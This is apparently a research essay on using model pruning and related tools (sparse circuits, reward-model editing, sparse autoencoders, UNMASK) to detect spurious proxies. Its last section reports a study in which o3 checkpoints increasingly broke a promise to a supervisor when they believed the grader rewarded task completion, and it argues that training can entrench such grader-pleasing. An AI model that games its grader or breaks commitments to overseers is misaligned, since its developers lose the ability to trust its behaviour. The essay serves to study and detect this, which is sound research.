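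Which abilities a model loses first depends on what someone prunes and how they test the abilities. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that removing more than 30% of the weights harmed recall of facts, but models could still learn from examples in the prompt after 60% were removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that models repeated less of their training text word for word as more redundant attention heads were removed. If models also memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, pruning could remove those exceptions before the shortcut. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) found that pruning harms reasoning more than storing weights less precisely does, and that reasoning collapses at moderate sparsity.

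More recent results suggest that pruning can make an ability less reliable without removing it. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) pruned models that contain many "experts", which are separate blocks, only a few of which process each token. They gave each model up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each coding problem. After they removed half the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash, its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 75.8% of the original level, but the share of problems it solved at least once was 100.4% of the original level.

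The type of pruning mattered a great deal. When Song and Zheng narrowed the layers inside GLM-4.7-Flash to a similar total size instead of removing experts, the share of problems solved at least once fell to 18.8% of the original level. The difference is partly because removing experts leaves computation per token nearly unchanged. Heavier pruning also made successes much rarer. With half its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 22 attempts per problem to reach a target that the original reached in 20, and with 80% removed it needed 1,319.

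A proxy that seems to vanish between rounds might only have become rare. If a pruned model still uses the proxy once in 1,000 outputs, an observer who samples ten outputs has a 99% chance of missing it. Retraining could then make it common again.

### Pruning a reward model

The cheapest realistic test of the loop would use a reward model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to train a language model. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, whatever their quality, so the experimenters would know which proxies to track. They could also set a proxy's strength, for instance by selecting training pairs so that the longer answer wins 55%, 75% or 95% of the time.

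No published study appears to prune a reward model in rounds while tracking a known proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest, with a reward model whose internal factors must be sparse and non-negative. The model's scores were less correlated with answer length than those of comparable ordinary models, and accuracy on a set of hard comparisons rose by 2.0 to 2.7 points. However, the method doesn't remove weights in rounds, and because both constraints were introduced together, the result doesn't show the effect of sparsity alone.

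Even if pruning removed the preference for length, training could shift to other spurious features, such as formatting, because these features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one feature from a reward does not remove the pressure to exploit the reward. An observer who tracked only length would miss the shift and record a success. The experiment would therefore have to measure several proxies after every round, including some that nobody had tried to remove.

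The data may not be enough to determine which associations are genuine either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited comparisons aren't enough to distinguish the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. This is a version of the problem that two worlds can produce the same pooled data.

Direct editing is already cheaper than the loop when someone knows the proxy. *HARVE* (2026) starts from a small set of paired answers, one good and one that exploits a cue such as length or polish. The method finds the internal directions that distinguish the two kinds of answer. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, and $w_r$ is the vector that turns the model's internal state into a score, the edit is

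$$w_r' = w_r - U U^\top w_r .$$

Editing methods of this kind need no retraining. But, as *BiasReducer* (2026) points out, they generally correct a bias that someone has specified in advance. The loop would be worth the extra work only if it revealed a bias that nobody had specified.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Reading a proxy directly from a mask would be easier if each behaviour depended on only a few weights. With this aim, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models to predict Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually raised the sparsity until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Removed weights could return if later steps made them large enough, so this is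 a re-sparsification loop that chooses a new mask at every step. It is also plain pruning, because it uses only the ordinary loss and the size of the weights.

The team then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit here is a set of nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and the weights that connect them. Extracting one takes a second round of pruning, this time of nodes:

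1. Give every node $i$ a score $\tau_i$, and multiply its activity by 1 if the score is positive and by 0 otherwise.
2. Replace each deleted node's activity with its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, as with masks over weights, to lower both the error on the task and the number of nodes.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed target loss, usually 0.15.

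Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double quotes, and an attention head copied the answer to the end of the string. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

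Another circuit relied on something close to an unintended proxy. The task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sat inside another list. The model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and wrote two if the average was high enough, rather than counting brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. Dense models of similar ability made the dilution error as well.

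This is the best evidence that pruning can help people find a proxy, because nobody had to suspect the averaging rule beforehand. The researchers still had to choose the task, spend roughly a day interpreting each circuit, and recognize that averaging was not the intended rule. The evidence came from reading one sparse circuit, not from changes between rounds of pruning.

The method takes too much compute to use on leading models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. By the earlier estimate, matching an 8-billion-weight dense model would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The team has also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps between the two, and used this setup to change a dense model's choice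 of quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Circuits that the model does not use

A circuit can perform a task without being the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing deleted nodes with their averages is an imperfect check. A later replication on models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found several signs that those circuits misrepresent the model.

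One test used a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. For example, one node tracked the gender of the first name in a sentence only after pruning.

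The most relevant test contained a spurious association by design. Each sentence named two people, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model did not depend on that shortcut, as it was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender sentences. Pruning ran 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong on nearly all the same-gender sentences.

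Pruning had produced a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on. Anyone who read the mask would have wrongly attributed the spurious association to the model, when it came from the examples used to choose the mask. The outcome also varied with the random start, so a single mask could have pointed to either rule.

These findings are about extracting circuits and leave open whether sparse training itself is useful. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than using averages and may have made them less faithful. One suggested remedy is to keep random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the other nodes active during pruning, rather than deleting everything outside the circuit at once, and to require the circuit to work with all of these subsets. This would make it harder to find a set of deletions whose effects happen to cancel out.

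Magnitude pruning does not search for a mask that performs a chosen task, so it should be less prone to this error. But retraining can still produce a new solution within the mask. A shortcut in the pruned and retrained network is evidence about the original only if the original also responds to the feature the shortcut uses. Checking this requires changing that feature in the input and seeing whether the original network's predictions change.

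### Tools that name a feature before testing it

Some methods begin with that check. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model, which sees the examples but not their labels, to propose cues and express each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They then run the programs on the training data and keep a cue if its association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another. The rewriting test described earlier comes last, and a second language model checks each edit.

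Even a strong association can fail that test. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The cues were mostly sentiment words, which are core features of that task. None of the 13 they could test had a significant effect when the rewriting preserved the meaning.

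The confirmed cues can also guide training. Reweighting the examples and combining BERT with a shallow model that saw only the cues raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. On online comments labelled toxic or harmless, training with groups based on the discovered cues raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a collection of answers that people have judged. They found associations with length, list items and headings, and an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in the safety questions. They did not test a reward model here, so these results describe only the data. The method also misses any cue that a short program can't express, such as a topic or a style.

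Researchers can instead use sparse autoencoders to switch off individual internal features of a model. SAEBench, a set of tests for these autoencoders, includes one on removing spurious correlations, which *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes. A classifier learns to predict people's professions from the autoencoder's features, using data in which gender and profession are correlated. The test then switches off the features that encode gender and measures accuracy on balanced data. The paper's modified autoencoder did better than the standard one at every setting on the small model Pythia 160M. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard version had a slight advantage when few features were active at once. The quality of the autoencoder therefore affects how cleanly researchers can remove a shortcut.

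In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) removed a known shortcut from image classifiers using very few labels. They trained an autoencoder on the activity of the classifier's second-to-last layer. They calculated the correlation between each autoencoder unit's activity and the presence of the shortcut in labelled images, and switched off the 1% of units with the highest correlations. They did not change the classifier's weights.

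With 50 labelled images, 25 with the shortcut and 25 without, the method raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.3% on the ISIC skin lesions and from 67.9% to 81.8% on Waterbirds. All 50 images came from one class, for example benign lesions with and without a coloured patch. DFR, which retrains the last layer, reached 20.6% on ISIC and 78.4% on Waterbirds with 25 images from each of the four groups. The method was less successful in AlexNet, an older network, where it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 20.2% to 45.6%, while DFR reached 58.4%.

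| Method | What it needs that the loop does not | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | A language model that can propose cues and judge whether an edit preserves the label | Which named cues change the predictions |
| Sparse-autoencoder removal | Examples labelled for a known shortcut | Which internal features to switch off |
| HARVE | Pairs of good answers and answers that exploit a cue | How to correct the score |
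| Repeated pruning and retraining | Nothing beyond the model and its training data | Which weights, predictions and features changed, without saying which are spurious |

The loop needs the least information, but its output is the hardest to use. It might still suggest candidate proxies. For example, a person could read the examples that stay stable across sparsities, as in Du and colleagues' work, and test any pattern they noticed with rewritten sentences. The baseline to beat would be a language model reading the same number of randomly chosen examples.

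### A proxy that training always rewards

All these tools work best when the proxy is a visible property of the input or output. A language model may instead learn to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

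The team, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents such as articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers some behaviour $f$ and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

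$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ the developers', and each rate is how often the model does $f$.

They applied this to checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

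Training has no reason to remove this proxy. Suppose that the grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and that it fails to reward the intended answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tasks. A model that always gives the intended answer earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average. A model that tries to please the grader, and misjudges what the grader wants on a share $\delta$ of tasks, earns $1-\delta$. The difference is

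$$(1-\delta) - (1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \delta .$$

If the grader is perfect and the model predicts it perfectly, both shares are zero and the two strategies earn the same reward. If the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks and the model still predicts it perfectly, pleasing the grader earns 0.02 more. Pursuing the proxy lowers reward only when the model mispredicts the grader, and training can correct that by improving the model's predictions instead of changing its aim.

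In Waterbirds, by contrast, a network that uses only the background gets 5% of its training images wrong, and training can reduce those errors by using the bird. Reward-seeking produces no such errors. A pruning method that depends on the training signal would keep the weights behind reward-seeking because they help earn reward, and retraining would strengthen them wherever the grader is flawed. Magnitude pruning might still damage those weights if they happened to be small. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If a single mechanism serves that many tasks, pruning might even preserve it longer than the skills specific to each task.

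Experimenters could test this by pruning an early and a late checkpoint to the same sparsities, measuring the grader gap in both after every cut and every retraining, and comparing the results with random pruning. They would know in advance that the late checkpoint has much more of the proxy. For a less expensive test, they could use models with a known aim. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks their measurement correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

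Pruning could interfere with the measurement, which requires the model to learn new facts from documents. Recall of facts is among the first abilities to degrade when a language model loses weights, so a pruned model might show a smaller gap because it never learned what the grader prefers. The experimenters would have to ask each pruned copy what the grader prefers and exclude those that answered incorrectly. They could also measure the gap between two authorities other than the grader, since that gap stayed comparatively flat during o3's training. If pruning lowered the grader gap while the model still knew the grader's preferences and could still do its tasks, that would be evidence of a specific effect.

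Learning a mask that directly reduces the grader gap would be more promising than plain pruning, because the two sets of documents provide the disagreement that ordinary training lacks. But someone would first have to suspect that the model had learned to produce what its grader favors.
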